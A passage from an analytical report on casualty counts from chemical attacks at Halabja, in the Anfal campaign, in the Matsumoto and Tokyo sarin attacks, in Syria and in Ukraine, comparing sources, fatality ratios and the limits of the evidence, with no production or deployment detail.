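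### Why there is no exact count

Some survivors went into the mountains and others to hospitals in several Iranian cities, then to two refugee camps, one near the Persian Gulf and one near the Iraqi border. Families lost track of their children. Peregraf's *Halabja’s Endless Grief* reports that in 2023 about 75 families were still searching for missing sons and daughters.

The dead were no easier to count. The Iranians buried them hastily under a thin layer of dirt. Iraqi forces retook the town in July and levelled almost every building with dynamite and bulldozers, while some bodies still lay in the streets. Before the gas attack, Iran had shelled Halabja for three days and Iraq had bombed it for several hours, so some of those killed that week did not die of gas. Reporters who arrived soon after saw many bodies without wounds, which suggests that gas killed most of them, but nobody examined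 every body.

Governments also disputed who was to blame. Iran flew journalists in to see the bodies, and Iraq blamed Iran. American officials suggested that Iranian shells containing a cyanide compound had killed many of the victims. In The Trench, Zanders gives several reasons to reject that account. Doctors took the victims' blue skin as a sign of cyanide, but it is also consistent with nerve agent poisoning, and tabun, a nerve agent that Iraq had, can release hydrogen cyanide as it breaks down. There is hardly any public evidence that Iran had the stocks or training for such an attack. An Iraqi intelligence telex from April 1988 also mentions a video of "the Iraqi chemical attack on Halabja". Because of the dispute, much of the early investigation focused on which gas had killed people, and therefore whose it was, rather than how many had died.

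### Why Halabja was so much worse

Human Rights Watch documented 40 gas attacks on Iraqi Kurds between April 1987 and August 1988. The attack on Halabja killed several times as many people as the other 39 combined. Recorded deaths in those 39 total 580 to 950, though Human Rights Watch gives no figure for several of them. The next deadliest attack, on the villages of Sheikh Wasan and Balisan, killed 225 to 400 people, and that figure includes two busloads of men and boys who survived the gas and then disappeared from custody. Only one other attack, on the village of Goktapa, killed more than a hundred.

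Iraqi forces carried out all forty attacks, using mustard gas, nerve agents or both. Halabja differed mainly in the scale of the raid and the number of people exposed. Iraq's air force attacked the crowded town for hours, and AFP describes planes circling above it for five. Most of the town's men had withdrawn to the hills, leaving women, children and old people without masks. They had little medical care until they reached Iranian doctors. In the mountain valleys that Iraq gassed more often, the villages were much smaller, the peshmerga had masks from Iran by the summer of 1987, and villagers had learned to flee to higher ground.

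Halabja supports the second premise on every estimate of the deaths. The highest estimate is 7,000, and killing that many took an air force and repeated sorties. But the death toll at Halabja is not an upper limit for such attacks. The usual range of deaths is about 5% to 8% of a population of 60,000, and a similar raid on a larger or more crowded place might have killed more.

### The survivors

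Death tolls leave out most of the harm mustard gas did, and some of its effects appear years after exposure. *Long-term effects of sulfur mustard on civilians' mental health* cites a study of 34,000 exposed Iranians, of whom 42.5% had lung complications, 39.3% eye complications and 24.5% skin complications. It also reports that roughly 45,000 soldiers had lasting effects. If about 5,000 Iranians died of gas during the war, about nine survivors had long-term illness for each person killed.

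It is less clear whether the gas also shortened survivors' lives. *A 39 Year mortality study of survivors exposed to sulfur mustard agent* compared exposed people with an unexposed group. The exposed group had 42.28 deaths per 10,000 people, about 23% more than the unexposed group's 34.51. Death rates were highest among people with severe lung damage. But the study found no significant difference in how long the two groups survived.

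If those rates are annual, as their size suggests, the difference is about eight extra deaths a year for every 10,000 survivors. That would mean about 50 extra deaths a year among the 64,190 people on the Iranian register, or roughly 2,000 over four decades. This is a crude extrapolation, and the survival result is also consistent with a much smaller effect. Still, late deaths could plausibly add substantially to the roughly 5,000 deaths during the war.

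Civilian deaths need to be assessed separately, since soldiers were presumably fitter than average before exposure. Rabiee, Ghanei and colleagues (2022), in *Mortality rate of people exposed to Mustard Gas during Iran-Iraq war*, used the veterans' foundation's records to trace deaths among the people of Sardasht over 32 years. These records cover only registered victims, so people who died early or had mild symptoms may be missing.

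Evidence from Iraqi Kurdistan is more limited. *Health perspectives among Halabja's civilian survivors of sulfur mustard exposure*, a study based on interviews with people who have breathing problems, cites an unpublished government report that about 6,000 mustard gas survivors are registered there. The head of a victims' society told Yarahmad, a reporter for the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw, that 88 survivors had died of their wounds since 2003 and that more than 400 still needed treatment. Adding those 88 deaths to Resool's list would raise it by less than 3%. A specialised hospital opened in Halabja in 2019, but its doctors told Shafaq News that they lack essential medicines and equipment.

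The Kurdistan Regional Government writes that studies have documented higher rates of miscarriage and congenital abnormalities among exposed people. Such effects are possible because mustard gas damages DNA, but *Birth defects in Iraq and the plausibility of environmental exposure*, a 2012 review, found no publications on birth defects in the exposed population of Kurdistan.

Counting only deaths therefore makes mustard gas look milder than it is, and can make a large attack look minor. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed fleeing families and peshmerga at Shanakhseh, killing as many as 28 people and injuring some 300, by a local commander's estimate. If serious injuries are counted along with deaths, that attack could well exceed California's threshold of 50.

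### Gas and shooting in the Anfal campaign

Iraq shot far more Kurds than it killed with chemical weapons. In 1988 it carried out the Anfal, an eight-phase campaign against rural Kurds in which it destroyed villages and took their inhabitants away. Human Rights Watch's *Iraq's Crime Of Genocide* (1994) estimates that at least 50,000 and as many as 100,000 people died. The book draws on eighteen tons of captured government documents and interviews with more than 350 witnesses. Kurdish sources often give a figure of 182,000, which *A study on long-term trauma-related mental health outcomes among Kurdish survivors* cites.

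Most of the victims died in mass executions. At the village of Koreme, about fifteen soldiers with automatic rifles fired on a line of 33 men and boys, killing 27, according to a draft report reproduced by the website akaKURDISTAN. About as many people died in the gas attack at Shanakhseh.

Human Rights Watch treats Halabja as separate from the Anfal because the campaign targeted the countryside and Halabja was a town, though people often count it as part of the campaign. Without Halabja, the recorded gas deaths in the Anfal come to roughly 350 to 540, or about 1% of even the lowest estimate of deaths in the whole campaign. Some gas attacks have no recorded toll, so the real share was probably higher, but it would have to be many times higher for gas to have killed about as many people as the executions did.

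Gas nevertheless contributed to deaths that no count of gas victims includes. According to Human Rights Watch, Iraq used it partly to drive villagers from their homes so that soldiers could capture, relocate or kill them. Iraqi forces bombed more than thirty villages on the morning of 25 August 1988, at the start of the final phase. Few people died immediately in the attacks with recorded tolls, but the terror helped clear the villages.

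## The sarin attacks in Matsumoto and Tokyo, 1994–1995

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, attacked the city of Matsumoto with sarin in 1994 and the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing about twenty people in total. Iraq had used its air force to kill several thousand people at Halabja in 1988. The two sarin attacks are important evidence of what a group without state backing can do with a chemical weapon, and Japanese doctors recorded the injuries far more closely than anyone could at Halabja.

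### Matsumoto

Aum members released sarin in a residential part of Matsumoto on the night of 27 June 1994. They were trying to kill three judges who seemed likely to rule against the sect in a land dispute. The judges survived, but the sarin killed people living nearby. *Sarin poisoning in Matsumoto, Japan* (Morita, Yanagisawa and colleagues, 1995) reported seven deaths. *Other Violent Incidents*, from Japan's Ministry of Justice, gives eight. The eighth victim was a woman who never recovered and died in 2008.

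Counts of the injured differ much more. The ministry's figure of about 140 comes from criminal trial records, while Morita and colleagues put the number poisoned at about 600, including rescue workers. Stone (2007), in *The “Worried Well” Response to CBRN Events*, a study for the US Air Force, gives a breakdown that accounts for the larger figure: 58 people admitted to hospital, 253 treated as outpatients, 277 who had symptoms but never sought help, and seven dead, for a total of 595. A count based on medical records would miss nearly half of the injured. With eight deaths, the fatality ratio is about 5% using the trial figure and a little over 1% using Morita and colleagues' figure.

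### How many people died in Tokyo

On 20 March 1995, during the morning rush hour, Aum members released sarin on five subway trains heading for Tokyo's government district. The death toll has risen several times since. The next day, the Moscow Times' *Suspect Also Injured In Nerve Gas Assault* reported eight dead. *The Sarin Disaster in Tokyo*, an early medical account by Rutting, Henmi and colleagues, gives ten. The figure then settled at 12, which *Deliberate chemical attack* (Byers, 2014) still used.

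According to the encyclopedia article *Tokyo subway sarin attack*, the official toll rose to 13 when the authorities recognised that sarin had caused another death. In March 2020 a woman died after 25 years confined to bed, and news outlets differ on whether to count her. Jiji Press's *Ex-ER Doctor Recalls Fear Treating Victims in 1995 Sarin Attack* (2025) gives 14 dead, while ABC News's *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* (2025) gives 13 and mentions her separately. The Ministry of Justice gives 13.

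### How many were injured

Estimates of the injured range from about 1,000 to more than 6,000, mostly because they measure different things. The lowest estimate includes only people who were at least moderately ill. According to Stone, 278 hospitals and clinics saw 5,510 patients, of whom 17 were critically ill, 37 severely ill and 984 moderately ill. These three groups total 1,038, close to the 1,046 people hospitals admitted. The moderately ill could not walk, and the severely ill also needed help to breathe.

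Some writers count everyone who went to a hospital as injured. Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, reports more than 5,500 injured, which appears to refer to the same 5,510 patients. *Domestic Terrorism With Chemical or Biological Agents* more carefully describes them as people who sought medical care.

The Ministry of Justice's figure of more than 5,800 injured counts people who received payments under a law to compensate Aum's victims. *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors* (Sugiyama, Matsuoka and colleagues, 2020) gives the highest figure, 6,226 people who filed injury reports with the police. That figure seems to include the dead, since the paper also counts 6,213 survivors, 13 fewer.

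The benefits figure is probably the best single count of people harmed to any degree, because it doesn't depend on who reached a hospital that morning. St Luke's International Hospital, which treated the most victims, saw about 640 people on the day and another 1,400 during the following week. But the benefits figure doesn't show how badly people were hurt.

### The lightly affected

Several writers have claimed that most of the 5,510 patients were "worried well", frightened people whom the sarin had not harmed. Stone collects their estimates, which mostly run from 74% to 85%, and doubts all of them. He could not obtain the government report behind two of the figures, and he found no scientifically valid study of the question.

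He suspects that some researchers counted every outpatient as unharmed. The numbers fit this suspicion, since one paper he cites reports four times as many unexposed people as exposed, close to the 4.3-to-one ratio of patients who were less than moderately ill to the rest.

Doctors at St Luke's could better distinguish poisoning from anxiety by checking patients' pupils. Anxiety can produce most symptoms of mild sarin poisoning, such as nausea and a tight chest, but it doesn't shrink the pupils to pinpoints. *Sarin Poisoning on Tokyo Subway* (Ohbu, Yamashina and colleagues) reports constricted pupils in almost all of the hospital's patients. About 530 of them were ill enough to be kept under observation for six hours but were not admitted. Adding roughly 500 such people to the 1,038 who were moderately ill or worse gives at least 1,500 people with real symptoms. That is already more than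 the number implied by any of the worried-well percentages, before counting mild cases at the other 277 hospitals and clinics. St Luke's was 400 metres from an affected station, so its patients may have had more exposure than most, and the total for the city remains uncertain.

Individual stories also suggest that hospitals missed real victims. One man who had walked past a station began vomiting at work and had trouble seeing. A doctor told him he had a cold and sent him away, and more than a decade later he still had eye problems. Another went home after treatment but returned to hospital within days with kidney failure. Many passengers sought help only when colleagues who had seen the news urged them to.

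The fatality ratio depends heavily on which of these people count as casualties. The table uses 13 deaths throughout.

| Who counts as a casualty | Number | Fatality ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the police injury reports | 6,226 | 0.21% |
| Everyone who received victims' benefits, plus the dead | About 5,800 | 0.22% |
| Everyone who sought care | 5,510 | 0.24% |
| Everyone with symptoms, at a minimum | About 1,500 | 0.9% |
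| Moderately ill or worse | 1,038 | 1.3% |
| Severely or critically ill only | 54 | 24% |

Some of the dead never reached a hospital, so the patient counts may leave them out. Adding all 13 deaths to the patient count in the last row would lower its ratio to 19% and barely change the others. Using 12 or 14 deaths instead of 13 makes little difference, but the choice of denominator changes the ratio more than a hundredfold.

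Much of the gap between Halabja's usual fatality ratio of 24% to 42% and Tokyo's 0.2% comes from who was counted. These figures make Halabja look at least a hundred times as deadly per victim, but among the severely ill alone, Tokyo's ratio is close to the bottom of Halabja's range.

The subway attack just exceeds California's threshold of 50. It left between 54 and 67 people dead or severely ill, depending on how many of the dead were also counted as severely ill.

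### In the hospitals

The fire department told St Luke's hospital at 8:16 a.m. that there had been an explosion on the subway, according to Jiji Press. The first patients walked in twelve minutes later, and 500 arrived within an hour. Across the city, ambulances took 688 people to hospitals. About 4,800 others went on foot or by taxi or car, so nobody could triage them before they arrived or direct them to less crowded hospitals.

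Doctors began treating patients without knowing what had poisoned them. A doctor who had treated victims in Matsumoto recognised the symptoms on the television news and telephoned St Luke's at 9:30, but Stone writes that hospitals generally did not learn the poison was sarin until about 11:00. *Gaps in Prehospital Care for Patients Exposed to a Chemical Attack* (Bourassa, Paquette-Raynard and colleagues, 2022) reports that staff at Keio University Hospital waited six hours for confirmation.

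Patients also exposed the people treating them to sarin. It affected 110 staff at St Luke's (23% by Byers's figures) and a tenth of the city's ambulance crews. At Keio, 15 clinicians fell ill while treating 85 patients, and six of the 15 needed an antidote. Most staff had mild symptoms, but a woman who tried to resuscitate a victim at the scene arrived at St Luke's in cardiac arrest. Sarin can pass from a patient to a nurse, but unlike a germ it does not multiply in the body.

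Most patients did well once they reached a hospital. Five people arrived at St Luke's in critical condition; two died and three recovered. The hospital admitted 106 others, and its doctors reported that 95% of patients had recovered and gone home within two to four days. The toll in Tokyo was therefore low partly because there were good hospitals close by, which Halabja lacked.

### The survivors

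Early studies found little lasting physical harm. Morita and colleagues reported that almost all symptoms in Matsumoto disappeared quickly, and Ohbu and colleagues found that patients' physical signs at St Luke's cleared up within weeks. Later surveys found more persistent symptoms. *Acute and chronic effects of sarin exposure from the Tokyo subway incident* (Okumura, Hisaoka and colleagues, 2005) describes a questionnaire that St Luke's sent out a year after the attack. Of the 303 people who replied, 45% still had symptoms, including eye problems, tiredness, headaches and fear.

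Sugiyama and colleagues analysed yearly questionnaires from 747 survivors between 2000 and 2009. In the first year, 79% of those who replied said their eyes tired easily, and in the last year 78% did. Between 60% and 70% reported blurred vision, compared with 2.3% of Japanese men in their forties in a national survey.

Those percentages probably overstate the damage among survivors as a whole. The 747 people make up 12% of all survivors, and survivors who still felt ill had more reason to attend the health checks where the charity running the survey handed out questionnaires. If 78% of the 302 people who replied in 2009 had tired eyes, that is about 236 people, or less than 4% of all survivors. The true share could be much higher, but the survey can't show what it is. The survey also relied on people's own reports and didn't measure how much sarin each person had breathed in.

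Studies with comparison groups are more persuasive, though small. *Chronic neurobehavioral effects of Tokyo subway sarin poisoning* (Yokoyama, Araki and colleagues, 1998) compared 18 patients with 18 other people six to eight months after the attack and reported lingering effects on the brain alongside post-traumatic stress. Three years after the attack, 56 police officers and rescue workers who had been at the scene did worse on a memory test than 52 unexposed men of similar age and occupation. Yokoyama's later review for Japan's health ministry, *東京地下鉄サリン事件による健康被害に関する研究の状況* (a survey of research on the attack's health effects), found 33 papers on long-term effects, most covering few patients, and called for a large study.

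Estimates of psychological harm vary with the definition. A five-year study that Stone cites found that fewer than 3% of victims met the full criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. A police survey put the figure at 20%, and 35% of responses in Sugiyama's data met a looser screening cutoff.

### What the low toll shows

Aum had scientists from Japan's top universities and a great deal of money. Stone counts 17 largely unsuccessful chemical or biological attacks by the group before the one on the subway. ABC News puts the death toll from all of Aum's crimes at 27.

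One interpretation is that groups without a state's resources can, in practice, kill only a small number of people with chemical weapons. If a rich and determined sect could kill only 13 or 14 people on crowded trains, most others would presumably do no better. A medical review, *Risks to emergency medical responders at terrorist incidents*, describes terrorists' attempts to use chemical agents as having "met with limited success to date", but it also presents small groups as capable of making such weapons.

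The most detailed evidence comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study led by former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig and based on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the sect. Some of its findings support the idea of a practical limit on harm. According to *Study*, a Fox News report on the research, Aum never found a way to spread its weapons precisely, and producing large quantities is probably still difficult for such groups.

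But the researchers concluded that Aum had eventually found a way and that "other terrorists are likely to do the same". Danzig compared the situation to Russian roulette, in which a series of failures offers little reassurance about the next attempt. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) describes several failings that another group might not share. Aum's leaders ran the weapons programmes themselves and exaggerated their progress to please the sect's founder, Shoko Asahara. They also shelved the work several times because they feared the police. Stone adds that Asahara ordered the subway attack because he expected a raid, and Byers argues that the group had already shown it could do worse.

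Some of these failings are easier to avoid than others. A different group could have more honest managers, but any group planning mass murder has to hide from the police, which takes time. Aum was also lucky that the Japanese police were, in the study's words, "remarkably lax". Japan has since banned the possession of sarin and set up specialist police units, so a group that avoided Aum's mistakes might still face obstacles that Aum did not. How much these mistakes matter for the future also depends on whether better advice, perhaps from an AI system, could prevent them.

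For the bounded-harm argument, Aum's record is better evidence of how often attempts succeed than of the casualty ceiling, because a hurried attack by people who could have done worse is a poor guide to the largest toll a release could cause. The study found that biological weapons are probably much harder for terrorists to make than chemical ones. That favours more concern about chemical weapons under an expected-harm rule but makes no difference under a worst-case rule. These conclusions rest heavily on one unusual sect, and NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* notes that analysts of bioterrorism have very few cases to work from.

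## Chemical attacks in Syria and Ukraine, 2012–2026

Syria's civil war began in 2011, and from December 2012 the government of President Bashar al-Assad used chemical weapons against opposition-held areas hundreds of times. One attack killed more than a thousand people, but most killed few or none. Doctors, rescue workers and people with phones documented many of the small attacks as well as the large ones. The Syrian record therefore shows what a typical chemical attack does better than the records of earlier wars, in which the worst cases got most of the attention.

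### Two counts of the attacks

The largest dataset comes from the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a German think tank. *Nowhere to Hide* (Schneider and Lütkefend 2019) covers 498 reports of chemical attacks between December 2012 and April 2018, of which GPPi accepted 336 and rejected 162. *Methodology* (Lütkefend and Schneider 2020) updates the count to 349 accepted out of 519 by May 2020.

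The researchers could not visit the sites, so they graded each report by the number and quality of its sources. They classed UN and OPCW investigators as authoritative sources. Primary sources were groups that responded to attacks or collected evidence directly, such as medical charities and the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue service. Secondary sources, such as news outlets, mostly processed evidence that others had gathered. The researchers gave social media posts the least weight.

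| Grade | Evidence required in the 2020 version |
|---|---|
| 3: comprehensively confirmed | One authoritative source, three primary sources, or two primary and two secondary |
| 2: established | Two primary sources, or one primary and two secondary |
| 1: credibly substantiated | One primary source, or two or more secondary sources or videos and images |
| 0: unsubstantiated or dismissed | Anything weaker, or a report that international investigators dismissed |

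GPPi describes every attack in the top three grades as confirmed, although a report from a single medical charity could be enough for grade 1. In 2019 each of these grades contained between 101 and 124 attacks, so only about a third of the 336 attacks met the strictest standard.

The total also depends on what counts as one attack. GPPi counts munitions that land within 1,000 metres and two hours of each other as a single attack. Where details are missing, the researchers merge possible attacks into one.

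The Syrian Network for Human Rights, a monitoring group, counts far fewer attacks. Its statement *The Twelfth Anniversary of the Largest Chemical Attack in Syria* (2025) lists 222 up to Assad's fall in December 2024. Both the Network and GPPi attribute about 98% of attacks to the government and the rest to the Islamic State (ISIS). Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent counts would be, because the Network is one of GPPi's primary sources.

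Different standards of evidence may explain part of the gap between the two groups' totals. Without the attacks in its lowest evidence grade, GPPi's 2019 total would fall from 336 to between 212 and 235, close to the Network's 222. But weak evidence probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the gap is widest in the north-west, where GPPi accepted 123 attacks and the Network about 75. GPPi has more confidence in its evidence from there and from Aleppo than from elsewhere, because local groups could work fairly freely and carry evidence into Turkey.

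Both totals are probably too low. Lütkefend and Schneider note that attacks without casualties leave less evidence, since nobody calls an ambulance or goes to hospital. They also suspect that government forces repeatedly used gas in areas held by the Islamic State in 2016 and 2017, where few people could report it. But some of the attacks they accepted may not have been chemical, since breathing difficulties have other causes. If the missing attacks were mostly harmless, the average attack was even less deadly than the recorded average.

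### Ghouta

Early on 21 August 2013, while many people were asleep, government forces fired rockets carrying sarin into Ghouta, a group of opposition-held suburbs around Damascus. Survivors described the night to New Lines for *The Continuing Tragedy of Ghouta’s Chemical Attacks*. A paramedic in the suburb of Zamalka recalled opening door after door and finding whole families dead, and later learned that his father and brother were among the victims. A woman who lost 22 relatives said nobody on the ground floor of her building survived.

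Government forces then shelled the same suburbs. According to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Eastern and Western Ghouta Sarin Attack*, a summary of evidence for a criminal complaint in Germany, the shells killed people who had climbed onto roofs to escape the gas. Others went back inside to escape the shelling and breathed in the gas. The wounded overwhelmed the hospitals, which were already short of medicine because of a government siege.

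UN inspectors visited five impact sites and found "clear and convincing evidence" of a chemical attack, but estimates of the death toll range from 281 to about 1,500. The table combines the Network's own count with figures that the Open Society Justice Initiative collected.

| Who made the estimate | Deaths | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| French government, minimum | 281 | Confirmed deaths |
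| British government | At least 350 | A minimum |
| Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) | 355 | Deaths among 3,600 patients at three hospitals |
| Syrian Observatory for Human Rights | At least 502 | Deaths it had confirmed within two weeks |
| Violations Documentation Center | 818 | Deaths in its database |
| Syrian Network for Human Rights | At least 1,144 | Victims whose names it collected |
| US government | 1,429 | Preliminary intelligence assessment |
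| French government, full estimate | About 1,500 | A model of the attack's effects |

The lowest figures are partial counts or minimums. MSF's figure excludes people who died at home, in the street or at other clinics. Britain published its minimum of 350 five days after MSF's announcement and may have relied on it. The French government could confirm 281 deaths but thought the real toll was about five times higher, so its estimate is close to the American one.

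The Syrian Network for Human Rights says in *The Eighth Anniversary of the Largest Chemical Weapons Attack* (2021) that it documented the 1,144 dead, 1,119 civilians and 25 opposition fighters, by name and other personal details. It also counted 5,935 people with breathing problems and symptoms of suffocation. A list of names is stronger evidence than a total without a published method, but this list is probably incomplete. As at Halabja, some families died together, leaving nobody to report them. Other families hid the cause of death. The woman who lost 22 relatives told New Lines that people had for years blamed dust inhalation because they feared reprisals.

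Those omissions could explain much of the difference between 1,144 and the American figure of 1,429, but not the difference in the number of children. The US government counted 426 children among the dead, and the Network counted 99. Even if all 285 people missing from the Network's list were children, its total would be only 384. Either the Network misclassified some children as adults, the two sources used different age limits, or the American figure is wrong.

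The Violations Documentation Center's list supports the Network's count of children but not its count of women. About 13% of the victims on the Center's list were children, or a little over 100, and about 31% were women, or roughly 250. The Network counted only 194 women, even though its list is longer. The two groups evidently disagree about who died as well as how many. The best-supported toll is at least 1,144 deaths. A toll of 1,400 or 1,500 is plausible, but nobody has published the names to support it.

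The fatality ratio was 16% by the Network's figures, well below the 24% to 42% that the usual figures give for Halabja. The ratio among MSF's patients was 10%, lower partly because it excludes people who died before reaching a hospital.

None of these estimates exceeds 1,500 deaths, so Ghouta is consistent with the bounded-harm argument's second premise, that past attacks have each killed at most a few thousand people. The highest estimate is less than half the 3,200 deaths that Shorsh Resool documented at Halabja.

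### One attack, three-quarters of the deaths

Ghouta accounts for about 76% of the chemical deaths the Network has recorded in Syria and about 54% of the injuries. The next table uses the Network's 2021 breakdown of the 217 attacks it attributes to the government. The Network describes Ghouta as four simultaneous attacks, but it isn't clear whether its total counts them as one or four, so the number of attacks in the other Damascus suburbs is approximate.

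| Place | Attacks | Deaths | Injured | Deaths per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghouta, 21 August 2013 | 1 or 4 | 1,144 | 5,935 | 286 or 1,144 |
| Damascus suburbs at other times | About 70 | 101 | 1,814 | About 1.5 |
| Damascus city | 31 | 13 | 319 | 0.4 |
| Idlib | 45 | 109 | 1,475 | 2.4 |
| Hama | 30 | 77 | 737 | 2.6 |
| Aleppo | 26 | 47 | 545 | 1.8 |
| Homs | 7 | 14 | 191 | 2.0 |
| Daraa, Deir ez-Zor and Latakia | 7 | 5 | 64 | 0.7 |
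| **All** | 217 | 1,510 | 11,080 | 7.0 |

Almost none of these attacks killed close to the average of seven people. Without Ghouta, the average falls to about 1.7. In Damascus city, 31 attacks killed 13 people, so at least 18 of them killed nobody. The Network has since raised the total number of deaths to 1,514, which barely changes the pattern. The five attacks it attributes to the Islamic State injured 132 people and killed none.

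The choice of agent explains much of the difference. Ghouta was a sarin attack, and most of the others used chlorine. Schneider and Lütkefend report that medical workers and first responders counted 188 deaths from chlorine and treated more than 5,000 people for its effects, a fatality ratio of a little under 4%. The ratio was about 20% by Fitzgerald's figures at Ypres, where the German army released far more chlorine at once.

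The exact share of attacks that used chlorine is less clear. The summary of *Nowhere to Hide* puts it at 89% or more of all attacks, but the study's list marks the agent in many attacks as unknown. Elsewhere the study counts at least 227 chlorine attacks among the government's first 324, or about 70%. The 89% figure seems to cover only attacks whose agent the researchers could identify.

Chlorine killed 188 people in at least 227 attacks, an average of less than one death per attack. A single attack, on Douma in Eastern Ghouta on 7 April 2018, killed at least 43 people. If the 188 deaths include those 43, the other 226 or so attacks killed 145 people, so at least 81 killed nobody. The true number must be higher, because some of the others killed several people.

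Douma was one of the two largest attacks after Ghouta. Chlorine sank into a basement where several families were sheltering from the bombardment. At least 43 people died and hundreds were injured. The attack would exceed California's threshold of 50 if at least eight of the injuries were serious.

The other was the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, a town in Idlib, on 4 April 2017. The Network counted 109 deaths from all 45 attacks in Idlib, so by its figures this one killed at most 109 people. According to Schneider and Lütkefend, government or Russian aircraft also bombed a hospital just after it had received victims. The bombing could have increased deaths from the gas by interrupting treatment, and could also have killed people directly.

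The Khan Shaykhun attack killed less than a tenth as many people as the Ghouta attack, although the same government used sarin in both. When one attack accounts for most of the deaths, the toll of a typical attack is of little use for estimating how many people the worst future attack might kill.

### What the attacks were for

Schneider and Lütkefend argue that the Syrian government used gas as part of a strategy of collective punishment. In their account, it bombed, besieged and gassed opposition areas to make life there unbearable, so that people would flee or turn against the rebels. The government may therefore not have considered the attacks failures, even though most had a low toll.

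The locations of the attacks support this interpretation. In spring 2015 rebels drove government forces out of most of Idlib province. Only three of the 58 chlorine attacks during the campaign hit places the two sides were fighting over, and most hit towns behind the rebel lines. By June the average target was nearly four settlements from the front, compared with just over one in March. The government was using scarce helicopters on towns it had no immediate chance of capturing, when they might have been expected to defend its retreating troops.

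Gas caused fear out of proportion to its share of the bombardment. During the final campaign against Eastern Ghouta in 2018, first responders counted more than 23,000 projectiles and 19 chlorine attacks. Survivors almost unanimously reported that fear of gas was widespread, partly because they remembered 2013. Basements protected people from shells but were dangerous in a gas attack, so no shelter felt safe. Douma surrendered the day after the attack of 7 April, and one member of a rebel group told researchers that chemical weapons had "settled the equation in favor of the regime".

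It is hard to know how much gas contributed to that surrender. Douma's people had endured years of siege, food was scarce, and the neighbouring towns had already fallen. The effect of gas on displacement is also hard to isolate. More than 500,000 Syrians had fled to neighbouring countries by 11 December 2012, almost two weeks before the first recorded chemical attack, so conventional violence had already caused a huge exodus. Schneider and Lütkefend write that chemical weapons were not the main form of mass violence in the war. Their evidence that gas spread terror is strong, but it doesn't show how many people fled gas rather than bombs.

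The Syrian war killed several hundred thousand people, and the 1,514 chemical deaths the Network recorded are well under 1% of that total. Gas also accounted for a small percentage of the dead in the First World War and the Iran–Iraq War.

The researchers also give a political reason for the low toll. Chlorine was easy to obtain and had civilian uses, so the government could keep using it after agreeing in 2013 to give up its declared chemical weapons. Because chlorine killed fewer people than sarin, attacks with it were less likely to make international headlines. If so, the many attacks with few deaths partly reflect what the government thought it could get away with, and it would be a mistake to treat them as repeated attempts to kill as many people as possible.

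### Discoveries since Assad's fall

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and Syria's new government has given the OPCW much better access to Assad's chemical weapons programme. In May 2026 inspectors found chemical munitions that his government had never declared, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta. The OPCW disclosed this in its monthly update of 26 May, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026).

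*Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), a UN News report on Global Issues, describes the Security Council's reaction to the find. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "momentous discovery". The OPCW had been unable since 2014 to confirm that Syria's declaration was complete. France's delegate said the find had only begun to reveal how much Assad had hidden. Russia's delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame.

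By September the OPCW had confirmed that the Syrian authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). Syria has also given the OPCW about 100,000 documents on its chemical weapons programme, according to the Syrian state news agency (Jeles, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*, 2026).

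So far these discoveries have provided more evidence of what Assad's government possessed than of how many people it killed. The documents could reveal unrecorded attacks, particularly in areas held by the Islamic State. Survivors can also now speak openly, which may add names to the list of the dead at Ghouta. In Zamalka, however, hundreds of gas victims lie in a mass grave alongside people killed by air strikes, so it may be too late to establish how some of them died.

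### Tear gas in Ukraine

Ukraine accuses Russia of using chemicals on the battlefield far more often than Assad's forces did, though mainly to irritate rather than kill. Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 cases since 2022, or about eight a day, in which Russian forces used munitions containing riot control agents, which are banned in war, or other toxic chemicals, according to a Reuters report in Dunya News, *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026).

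Troops needed medical attention in about 3,000 of the incidents, or roughly one in five, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). Neither report gives a death toll. The incident count is also hard to compare with Syria's, because Ukraine appears to count each use of a munition separately, whereas GPPi counts munitions that land close together within two hours as one incident. Under GPPi's rule, the Ukrainian total would probably be much smaller.

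The figures of 14,000 and 3,000 come from Ukraine. Outside support is strongest for a single incident in September 2024, when a Russian drone reportedly dropped a grenade into a Ukrainian trench. Laboratories approved by the OPCW confirmed that samples from the scene contained CS, a common tear gas. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* that the OPCW also says Ukraine handled the evidence according to OPCW standards.

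Ukraine's investigation, carried out with OPCW help, blamed the Russian military. The investigators relied partly on a video, posted by a pro-Russian Telegram channel, of a grenade falling on Ukrainian troops. Russia's envoy called the post a fabrication. Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of using them. In November 2026, 34 countries and the European Union urged Russia to stop and called for the OPCW's own mechanisms to identify the perpetrators.

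In 2024 the United States made a more serious accusation, that Russia had used chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. The Kremlin denied it. The laboratory results from the trench identified only CS, so they neither support nor refute the American claim.

Combining these incidents with the Syrian record would make chemical attacks look almost harmless on average. Adding 14,000 uses with no recorded deaths to the Network's 222 attacks would reduce the average from about seven deaths per attack to about 0.1, without changing the toll at Ghouta. An average across such different chemicals and purposes is therefore little help in judging what a nerve agent attack on a city could do.

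The gas may also have contributed to deaths, even though there is no death count. Reuters, as republished by Dunya News, cites Western intelligence findings that Russian forces use the gas to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of their trenches and then fire on them in the open. Anyone killed that way would probably be recorded as a victim of gunfire or shelling, as in the Anfal campaign.

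## Gas deaths outside the record of attacks: the Nazi gas chambers and Bhopal

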